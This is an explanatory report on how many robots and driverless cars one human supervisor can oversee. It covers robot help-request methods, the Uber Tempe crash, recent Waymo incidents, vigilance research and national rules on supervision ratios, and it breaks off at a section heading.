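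Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots with 10 supervisors on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs and manipulating a cube with a robotic hand. Their recommended method completed more tasks than the alternatives in all three and achieved up to 8.8 times the alternatives' return on human effort. But the supervisors were computer programs that needed no time to interpret a situation correctly or switch between robots. Cummings and Mitchell found that real operators lose most time to problems they have not noticed, so the simulation does not show that a person could support ten such robots.

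A physical test used four robot arms and two people, who worked over the internet. Each arm pushed a small cube towards a target, for a total of 1,000 pushes per trial. The method again did best, but only by a small margin. One problem was that people chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so the software learned to be unsure which to make, even though any of them would have worked and the robot didn't need help.

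### Asking when several answers remain plausible

An instruction can also be ambiguous. If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter, the robot should ask which one they mean. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo for such cases.

KnowNo uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to write four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each of the five. KnowNo then discards the options with low confidence. If one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

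Language models can be confidently wrong, so KnowNo sets its threshold with conformal prediction. This statistical method uses examples with known answers to set how many options to keep, so that the correct one is among them in a chosen share of cases.

Suppose a company accepts a 15 per cent error rate and has 400 example situations in which people have marked the correct step. For each, the software calculates the model's doubt about that step, which is 1 minus its confidence in it. It sorts the 400 doubts from smallest to largest and takes number 341, which is 401 × 0.85 rounded up. If that doubt is 0.8, the robot will keep every option in which the model has a confidence of at least 0.2. The guarantee is:

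probability that the remaining options include the correct one ≥ 1 − accepted error rate

In this basic version, the guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples the company might have collected. Ren and colleagues adjust the threshold so that the guarantee holds with 99 per cent probability for the set actually collected. For tasks with several steps, they use the model's lowest confidence across the correct steps, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

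The guarantee doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate, because a worse model leaves more options and asks more often. In the kitchen scenarios described below, GPT-3.5 would have asked in 86 per cent of cases to reach about the same share of correct plans that Google's PaLM 2 reached by asking in 67 per cent. But a guarantee that the robot completes its task rests on four assumptions:

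- New situations come independently from the same distribution as the examples.
- The person always answers correctly.
- The text description that the language model receives includes the relevant objects.
- The robot can physically carry out the step it chooses.

The guarantee also applies only on average. A robot could meet an 85 per cent target by succeeding in 95 per cent of easy cases and only 55 per cent of hard ones, if three quarters of the cases were easy.

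In simulated tests with bowls and blocks, KnowNo stayed closer to its target overall than the alternatives did. The two main physical tests each used one robot.

| Test | Target | Correct plans | Tasks completed | How often it asked | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials, 58% of steps | 38% |
| Mobile robot in a kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials | 51% |

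The kitchen robot met its target for correct plans but completed only 76 per cent of its tasks, presumably because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. It would also have kept its supervisor busy, but the researchers chose ambiguous instructions on purpose, so an ordinary day's work should produce fewer requests for help.

### What newer robots have achieved

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) used the uncertainty in such a model's output to decide when the robot should ask for help. Its detector was most reliable when trained on detailed labels of when help was needed, which take people a lot of work to produce.

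In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem that a robot can plan a task correctly and still fail to complete it. Their software estimates how far each proposed movement differs from what an expert would do. To choose the threshold for asking for help, it runs complete tasks at many possible thresholds and counts the failures, whether the robot misunderstood the task or dropped something. It then picks the threshold with the fewest requests among those that meet the failure target with enough statistical confidence.

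They tested three models on four sets of simulated tasks and met the target in 11 of 12 combinations, but the robots needed a lot of help. The best model's success rate rose from 62.8 to 72.0 per cent, with an expert, in this study another program, choosing the action at 49 per cent of decision points. On the longest tasks, the expert chose 66 per cent of the actions and the robot still failed more than half the time. If every decision took equally long, one person could supervise only about two such robots.

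The timing of the requests accounted for most of the improvement. When the robot asked equally often but at random, its success rate rose only to 65.5 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues tested help requests with real people and a real robot. Their software learned from 134 simulated explorations when to send an alert. It also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how useful a person's intervention would be. It sent most alerts when it predicted little progress, especially when help was likely to work.

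Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions, while also checking the objects it detected.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a useful intervention | | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

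The learned alerts helped the robot cover about 14 per cent more ground than the fixed rules did, with over a third fewer interruptions. In a separate simulation, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations with and without help. The robots explored 7.7 square metres more with help, which suggests they weren't about to recover by themselves.

Even so, at 10.7 alerts each in ten minutes, five such robots would send an alert about every 11 seconds, roughly as long as a robot took to start making progress again after an alert. Jiang and colleagues did not study several robots competing for one person's attention, which they leave to future work.

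### Asking before the supervisor steps in

Supervisors also intervene when no robot has asked for help, which takes time they could have spent on other robots. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) tested whether a robot could prevent this by asking at the right moments.

A simulated robot collected objects from grocery shelves while a person watched. It succeeded in 97 per cent of easy attempts, where its path was clear, and 75 per cent of hard ones, where there were obstacles. The person could interrupt any attempt and take over with a joystick.

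Researchers used data from 33 people to build a model in which a supervisor's trust is either high or low. The model estimates trust from how the robot has performed and how the person has responded. On hard attempts, it predicted that people would let the robot continue 94 per cent of the time when their trust was high but only 43 per cent when it was low. On easy attempts, they nearly always let it continue.

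The resulting trust-aware robot never asked for help on easy attempts. On hard ones, it asked unless the model's estimated probability of high trust was above 73 per cent. Another 18 people each made 20 easy and 20 hard attempts with this robot, and the same number with a robot that never asked for help. A successful attempt by the robot scored 3 points, a request for help 1, an interruption 0 and a failure −4. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other, and people also reported more trust in the trust-aware robot.

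The study shows that asking for help on hard tasks can be better than never asking. It doesn't show how much the estimate of trust contributed, because Mangalindan and colleagues did not test a robot that simply asked on every hard attempt. The model estimates that asking restores low trust 13 per cent of the time, but the uncertainty on that figure is 17 percentage points. Each person watched only one robot, so the higher score does not directly show that one person could supervise more robots.

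### When the surroundings change

A threshold that works well in one place can fail in another, even if the robot and its software stay the same. Suppose a delivery company calibrates its robots so that mistakes go uncaught in 5 per cent of decisions, at a time when 10 per cent of decisions happen in rain. The rate is 3 per cent in dry weather and 23 per cent in rain. In winter, half the decisions happen in rain, and the average rises to 13 per cent.

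Supervisors' workload also rises when the robots miss the most mistakes. If the robots ask for help with 2 per cent of decisions in dry weather and 20 per cent in rain, their overall rate of requests rises from 3.8 to 11 per cent when the share of decisions made in rain goes from 10 to 50 per cent.

The guarantee of conformal prediction doesn't cover this change, because it requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, note that this condition is hard to verify and often fails in practice. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), the method missed correct answers too often under one new mix of conditions and was more cautious than necessary under another.

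A new kind of problem may harm a robot's warning system more than a change in how often known problems occur. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system set to miss 5 per cent of failures. Its miss rate stayed close to that when the mix of failures changed, as long as its data included every type. When the data left out one type, the system missed far more failures as that type became common. A few examples from each kind of street may therefore protect a company better than thousands from a single kind.

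Collecting varied examples won't always be enough. In the case studies of *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), both conformal prediction and a version designed to tolerate some change fell short of the 90 per cent target in nearly all cases. A robot may also need recalibrating even if the street stays the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and different behaviour by operators as reasons.

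### Does each answer reduce later requests?

A supervisor's answer can get one robot moving and also teach the whole fleet. If 1,000 robots each meet the same new kind of barrier once a week, they send 1,000 requests about it every week, but they would send only one in total if the first answer taught them all how to pass it.

Experiments support a weaker version of this. The ring-threading robot that Hoque and colleagues trained with corrections succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts. A robot given a similar amount of extra data in the form of ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 24, so corrections at the right moments taught the robot much more. In the simulated fleet of 100, the return on human effort increased over time: the number of completed tasks grew faster than the amount of help the robots received. The return increased less with the four real arms.

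Liu and colleagues stored each expert correction in a memory the robot could consult. Over successive rounds, the robot's success rate rose and it asked for help less often. But every update changed the robot's behavior and confidence, so the old threshold no longer guaranteed the target. They had to recalibrate with new tasks after each round. Testing 10 thresholds on 100 tasks takes 1,000 runs with an expert available, which is easy in a simulator but slow with real robots.

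Human corrections are also less reliable than these methods tend to assume. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised simulated robots on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, but only 52 to 70 per cent of their corrections were better than the robot's own action. A robot that copied every correction would therefore learn many bad habits, so the study recommends treating corrections as soft guidance. Robots can also improve without additional human corrections, as in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trains shared software on the experience of up to 96 robots.

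Motional and Waymo both say their cars have become better at managing without remote help, but neither has shown how much of the improvement is due to learning from assistants' answers.

The workload also falls more slowly than the number of requests, because robots learn common problems first. Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests a day, of which 90 are routine and take 30 seconds each, while 10 are unusual and take 5 minutes each, for a total of 95 minutes of work. If the robots learn to handle 80 of the routine cases, requests fall by 80 per cent, but the supervisors still have 55 minutes of work, including 50 minutes on the unusual cases.

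## Can a supervisor catch a failure the machine does not report?

Supervisors who only answer a machine's requests for help cannot catch a mistake the machine does not detect. Someone has to watch the machine, and even that may not be enough. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a supervisor responsible for only that car sat in the driver's seat.

Suppose a driverless car approaches a lane closed off with cones. If it stops and requests instructions from a remote assistant, it has reported the problem. If it drives between the cones without recognising the closure, the failure is unreported. If it requests instructions and the assistant wrongly replies that the lane is open, the mistake is the supervisor's. Hiring more assistants shortens the wait for a reply and may reduce wrong replies by giving each assistant more time, but it doesn't help when the car sends no request.

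### Answering requests and watching for mistakes

Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars meets 1,000 situations a month that its software cannot handle. The cars ask for help in 900 of them and fail to recognise the other 100. Assistants answer 2 per cent of the requests wrongly. The number of failures that nobody corrects is:

uncorrected failures = unreported failures × (1 − share of driving watched × chance of noticing in time) + requests × chance of a wrong answer

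| Arrangement | Unreported failures nobody catches | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants answer requests | 100 | 18 | 118 |
| Twice as many assistants, half as many wrong answers | 100 | 9 | 109 |
| Monitors also watch a tenth of the driving and notice 70% of failures | 93 | 18 | 111 |
| Monitors also watch all of it and notice 70% | 30 | 18 | 48 |

Only full monitoring makes a large difference, and it is expensive. If one monitor can watch five vehicles, as in the earlier staffing example, the fleet needs 600 monitors on duty. At the illustrative wage of $30 an hour, they would cost $6 per vehicle-hour, eight times as much as remote assistance at 40 to 1. Noticing 70 per cent of failures in time would also be hard, because a monitor who looks at five cars in turn, for two seconds each, looks away from each car for eight seconds at a time.

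Unreported failures also make a company's supervision ratio look better, because a car that drives into a closed lane without alerting an assistant takes up none of the assistant's time.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

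| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | The car, travelling at 44 mph, detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 seconds | The software reclassifies her several times, finally as a bicycle |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, and a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
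| 0.2 seconds | The car begins to slow and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing, so it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, which made her path harder to predict. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. The car reported the problem only when it was less than 4 metres from her.

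The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks and overseeing operators poorly, and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and managers rarely watched the camera recordings of operators. The NTSB listed two further factors: Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross the road while impaired by drugs.

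The supervision ratio was 1 to 1, the most generous a company would normally consider, and nobody caught the failure in time. Watching can still help, since an attentive operator would probably have done better, but Uber needed some way of knowing whether its operators were paying attention.

A remote assistant who waits for requests has even less chance in an emergency this short. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to NTSB investigators.

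### A wrong answer in Austin

A car can also detect its uncertainty, stop, send the right question and still do the wrong thing. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of such a case. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop.

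The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. While it waited, three other vehicles passed the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question: was this a school bus with active signals? Another vehicle passed, and the assistant replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not explained the assistant's answer or determined a probable cause. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or had received outdated information over a slow connection. Both explanations look unlikely. Waymo told Markey that it accepts foreign licences from its overseas assistants, but this assistant was in the United States. The stop arms were still out when the car moved, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have hidden them.

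The car could reject bad advice, but that gave little protection when its software could not answer the question itself. A wrong "no" sent the car past children boarding a bus, while a wrong "yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting for a minute. A company could therefore require a second assistant to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus.

Waymo had already tried to fix a related problem, in which cars that had stopped for school buses sometimes set off again too early. It acknowledged the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and updated the software of about 3,000 vehicles. The January incident came a month after that filing, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another on 25 March.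 In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

Some of those cars may have asked for help, as the one in January did. Better software would be the main remedy for cars that set off without being advised to. Cars that followed bad advice point to a problem with the assistants or what they could see. A count of violations alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Human drivers broke the same law, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger vehicles.

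### Closed freeway lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists thirteen cases of its cars driving into freeway roadworks in spring 2026. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

Because the cars share their software, a mistake by one suggests that the others may make it too. If the seven cars arrived one after another at the same roadworks, someone who noticed the first could have kept the other six away. A Waymo safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix cases on 20 April, nine days after the first and one day after the other five. The filing does not include the date when anyone at Waymo first learned of the 11 April case.

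Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and resumed freeway trips on 25 June, but the problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came after a 6 November software update meant to reduce the risk, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

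Another Waymo car tried to overtake a police "traffic break" in San Francisco on 6 November, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The officers managed to hold back the Waymo car too, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

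On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each apparently covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

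The other recall concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a lightly sourced article, describes a collision on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times confirms that the car lost sight of an officer whose directions it had been following. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

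### Did the cars ask for help?

The evidence doesn't establish that all these incidents were unreported failures. Waymo's filing on the spring incidents describes the thirteen entries without mentioning whether any of the cars contacted an assistant. Rivers, Wilkins and AutoSpies describe what the cars did in the incidents behind the November recalls, but not whether the cars requested assistance.

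Waymo's spring filing gives two causes, with different implications for whether a car could have requested help. In some cases, the software may have failed to recognise the roadworks. Nothing would then prompt the car to request help with the closure, though it might request help with something else nearby, such as a sudden queue. In other cases, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Those cars may have detected the cones and driven through anyway, and they could have requested help from an assistant before or afterwards. Wilkins quotes a similarly ambiguous phrase about the autumn incidents, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

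Waymo also wrote in the spring filing that it had made changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters a freeway construction zone. This suggests that assistants could previously do too little for a car already in one. The car might have asked for help and received none that was useful, or the assistants might have had no way to step in unasked. Waymo presumably has a record of each request, its time and the answer, which would show what happened.

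The May collision looks more like an unreported failure, because the junction appeared clear to the car. But the car might have sent a question and moved before anyone answered, as Waymo's cars often do with routine requests.

Many of the people known to have noticed these mistakes were not supervising the cars. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them, reported violations. Highway patrol officers stopped the car at the traffic break. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger recalls that he and his fiancée feared for their lives as police chased their robotaxi through roadworks in May. A robot alone in a warehouse aisle or a mine at night has no such witnesses, so its owner can't rely on complaints to reveal its mistakes.

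### Why people miss failures

People paid to watch would catch some of these mistakes, but attention fades quickly when little happens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved one step round a blank dial every second and press a key whenever it moved two steps at once. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the fourth.

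People also miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task like screening airport luggage. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A monitor of driverless cars may watch for hours without seeing a serious mistake, so the share missed could be higher still. But rarer failures still mean fewer misses in total. In that experiment, the number of missed tools fell from about 3.5 to 0.3 per hundred images.

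People also tend to stop checking a machine that is reliable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. People whose system performed at a constant level noticed about a third of its failures, while those whose system alternated between good and poor performance noticed about 82 per cent. People who had only the engines to watch noticed nearly all the failures, so the other tasks explain much of the problem.

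Overreliance on automation can lead people to ignore evidence in front of them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task. Some had only instruments, and others also had an automatic aid that pointed out important events. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

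A supervisor who notices a failure may still need time to regain situation awareness, an understanding of what is nearby, what it means and what will probably happen next. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues studied drivers in a simulator who took back control after a period of automated driving. The drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, and a car at 65 mph covers more than a kilometre in 40 seconds. A remote monitor who was just watching another street may need longer.

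Monitors also make errors when they have too little to do, so reducing their work is only a partial answer. For *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues ran four-hour sessions in which supervisors of simulated vehicles had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The supervisors were distracted almost half the time, but even among the five best performers, four were distracted more than a third of the time. The second-best performer switched his attention back to the vehicles at intervals, which was apparently enough. People may do better with regular checks than with an instruction to concentrate all day.

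Most of these figures come from simplified tasks, and professionals with good displays may miss fewer failures. But the experiments provide no evidence that supervisors notice every failure, so a company that assumes its own do needs other evidence.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic case against leaving people to supervise machines. Designers automate the work they can specify and leave people the rest, which is likely to include the hardest cases. The operator takes over mainly when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine work. But the operator gets little practice because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

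Her argument fits how robots learn to handle common problems first and leave the unusual ones to assistants. She also points out that companies often automate a task because the machine decides faster or uses more information than a person can, so a person cannot check every decision as it happens.

Experiments support part of this. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that with more automation, people generally performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. They were most likely to do worse after a failure once the machine went from presenting information to choosing what to do.

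Other studies suggest that this does not always happen. Jamieson and Skraaning studied trained operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulation and did not find the expected trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Their operators knew the plant well, unlike the students in many laboratory experiments.

Some skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, even though they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. This suggests that robot supervisors should practise diagnosis more than joystick control.

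A large fleet can give people more practice at rare problems than ordinary drivers get. If each car meets a certain kind of emergency once in ten years, a fleet of 3,000 has 300 a year. Split among 345 assistants, that is less than one each, but a special team of 20 would handle 15 each. However, this practice comes only from emergencies that someone notices, so it gives assistants no experience of spotting a failure in a car that seems to be driving normally.

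### Independent monitors

A second automatic system can monitor continuously because it isn't subject to boredom. The Volvo in Tempe had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its experimental software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on. According to the NTSB's report, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

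A monitor of this kind is most useful if it does not share the weaknesses of the software it checks. A second program that looks for cones through the same camera may miss the same cones, but one that compares the car's position with the highway authority's list of closures does not need to detect cones. Waymo's changes in the spring included better identification of planned construction zones. However, a list cannot include a traffic break that police started two minutes ago. Automatic monitors also raise false alarms, which take up supervisors' time.

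Adding a second person may help less than expected. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that two-person crews missed about as many events as people working alone. If two assistants look at the same poor picture of a school bus, they may make the same mistake. A second answer is more useful if it comes from someone who has not seen the first and who, ideally, has a different camera view.

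### Audits and drills

Random audits can find failures that neither the machine nor its supervisor noticed. A reviewer watches a sample of recordings, including many from trips on which nothing seemed to go wrong. The chance of finding at least one failure is:

chance of finding a failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^(cases reviewed)

If a car makes a certain mistake in one case out of 10,000, reviewing 1,000 random cases gives about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A 95 per cent chance requires reviewing about 30,000 cases. At 30 seconds each, that is 250 hours of work, or $7,500 at the illustrative wage, which is cheap for a large fleet. Finding a mistake that occurs once in a million cases this way would cost about $750,000. Companies can reduce the cost by concentrating on dangerous situations, for instance by reviewing every encounter with a school bus.

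Reviewers can also miss things, and they see a failure only after it has happened. Their review is still useful if the same mistake would recur, as it did in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's school bus recall report, Waymo identified one incident in September 2025 partly by monitoring its cars in the field. Audits should cover the supervisors too. If Uber had regularly checked its recordings, it might have found that an operator was watching her phone. Checking a sample of assistants' answers would show how often they are wrong.

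In a drill, the company inserts a failure and checks whether the supervisor notices it. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Drills make failures less rare for the supervisor. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) that people missed fewer rare items after short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback.

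Drills also measure the share of failures that supervisors catch in time, which is only an assumption in the staffing formula. If supervisors catch 35 of 50 inserted failures, the company can estimate that share at 70 per cent, but only for the kinds of failure it included. Using recordings or simulated vehicles avoids creating a real hazard. Supervisors may learn to recognise artificial cases, so the examples have to vary.

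### Smaller workloads and a narrower domain

Cutting a monitor's load from five cars to two would shorten the gap between two-second glances at each car from eight seconds to two, but it would raise the cost from $6 to $15 per vehicle-hour. The Tempe crash shows that even assigning one person to each car doesn't guarantee attention. Rotating monitors every half-hour could help more and cost less, since the sharpest decline in Mackworth's experiment came after the first half-hour. Monitors could answer requests between periods of watching, which would keep them occupied without making them do both at once.

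Narrowing a robot's operating domain prevents some failures, so no one has to notice them. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. After Waymo's flood problems in May 2026, its temporary remedy included tighter weather limits and updated maps (NHTSA, 2026). Such a restriction can last until the company has evidence that new software works. Before Waymo's cars return to freeways, California's regulator wants the company to show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

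The company loses some trips this way, and others take longer. The approach also works only for conditions the company can identify in advance. Waymo can remove freeways from a map but not every junction where a police officer might start directing traffic. The limits can also create new problems. Hogan asks what a car should do if the police divert it onto a highway it is not allowed to use.

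## Do laws require a minimum number of supervisors?

A few laws or guidelines do set a minimum. China's national guidelines allow at most three driverless taxis per remote safety officer, Germany lets a remote driver drive only one vehicle at a time, and the United States normally allows a pilot only one small drone. Most other rules set no number and require a company to show that it has enough staff, or simply that people can oversee the machine.

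| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China, driverless taxis | At most 3 vehicles per remote safety officer | Trial guidelines, issued in 2023 |
| Germany, remote driving | One vehicle at a time per driver, and enough drivers | In force from December 2025 to November 2030 |
| US, small drones | One drone per pilot, unless the FAA grants a waiver | In force |
| US, drones beyond the pilot's sight | No single national ratio | Proposed in August 2025 |
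| California, driverless cars | An explanation of how the company sets staffing, and quick answers to emergency services | Adopted in April 2026 |
| UK, vehicles with nobody in charge on board | A licensed operator who deals with problems | Act passed in 2024, full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| EU, high-risk AI systems | Effective human oversight | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### China's three taxis per officer

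The Chinese limit comes from the Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). It applies only to fully autonomous taxis in designated areas, and only if the city government approves. Buses need a driver or safety officer on board, and lorries need one "in principle".

The limit is hard to apply because the guidelines also require someone on board any taxi with less than full autonomy. Their categories come from a national standard in which a "fully autonomous" vehicle has no restrictions on where or in what conditions it can operate. Today's driverless taxis work only in certain areas and conditions, so they belong one level lower, and a literal reading would require a safety officer in each car. WeRide nevertheless had more than 800 driverless taxis in service and testing in China by early 2026, so the cities that allow them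 evidently don't read the guidelines that way.

The ratio may also have little legal force. The guidelines word it as a requirement, but they set no penalty for exceeding three vehicles and leave enforcement to other laws, such as those on road traffic and workplace safety. The American research centre that translated the guidelines had found no final version by October 2025. A city can still make the ratio binding by writing it into a company's permit.

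The guidelines let local authorities set stricter requirements and do not mention looser ones. An industry newsletter republished by Human Progress claims that the requirement "has since loosened", but names no city or rule. It does cite company figures that offer some support. Pony.ai reported 20 cars per remote operator in early 2025 and aimed for 30 by the end of that year, and WeRide has since reported 40. Neither company could reach such a ratio under a limit of three cars per person, unless it counted safety officers separately from remote assistants. So cities have probably relaxed the limit, though the figures don't show which cities or how.

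### One driver, one vehicle

Germany has a stricter limit, but for a different job, driving vehicles remotely. The federal transport ministry's regulation *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) prohibits a remote driver from driving more than one vehicle at a time.

The regulation also requires the vehicle's keeper to have a "sufficient number" of remote drivers but doesn't define that number. The authority must withdraw the operating permit if the keeper no longer has enough. *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a guide by the law firm CMS, adds that a permit can carry conditions on how the company staffs its control station, such as requiring an extra safety supervisor.

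A company can still own more cars than it has drivers because drivers can switch cars between trips, as in the remotely driven taxi service that Yang studied.

The total delay, which is the time the picture takes to reach the driver plus the time a command takes to reach the vehicle, should also not exceed 0.2 seconds. If it does, the driver has to slow down until the vehicle travels no farther during the delay than it would have travelled in 0.2 seconds at its original speed. For example, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a vehicle doing 50 km/h must slow to 40 km/h.

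Germany regulates self-driving vehicles separately, under a 2021 law and a 2022 regulation. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024), a draft of the remote-driving regulation, mentions both as background. These rules require "technical supervision" by a person who can approve a manoeuvre or switch the vehicle off but does not steer it, which is much closer to remote assistance than to remote driving. The remote-driving regulation leaves the law on technical supervision unchanged, so its limit of one vehicle does not restrict how many self-driving vehicles a technical supervisor can look after.

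American drone law similarly starts with a limit. Section 107.35 of the federal aviation rules allows a pilot to fly only one small drone at a time, but the FAA can waive this rule. The waivers for Wing and Zipline described earlier set a separate ratio for each operation and tie it to conditions such as restricted land. Waivers can therefore reflect the surroundings, unlike a single national ratio, but the FAA has to examine each case.

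### Showing that there are enough people

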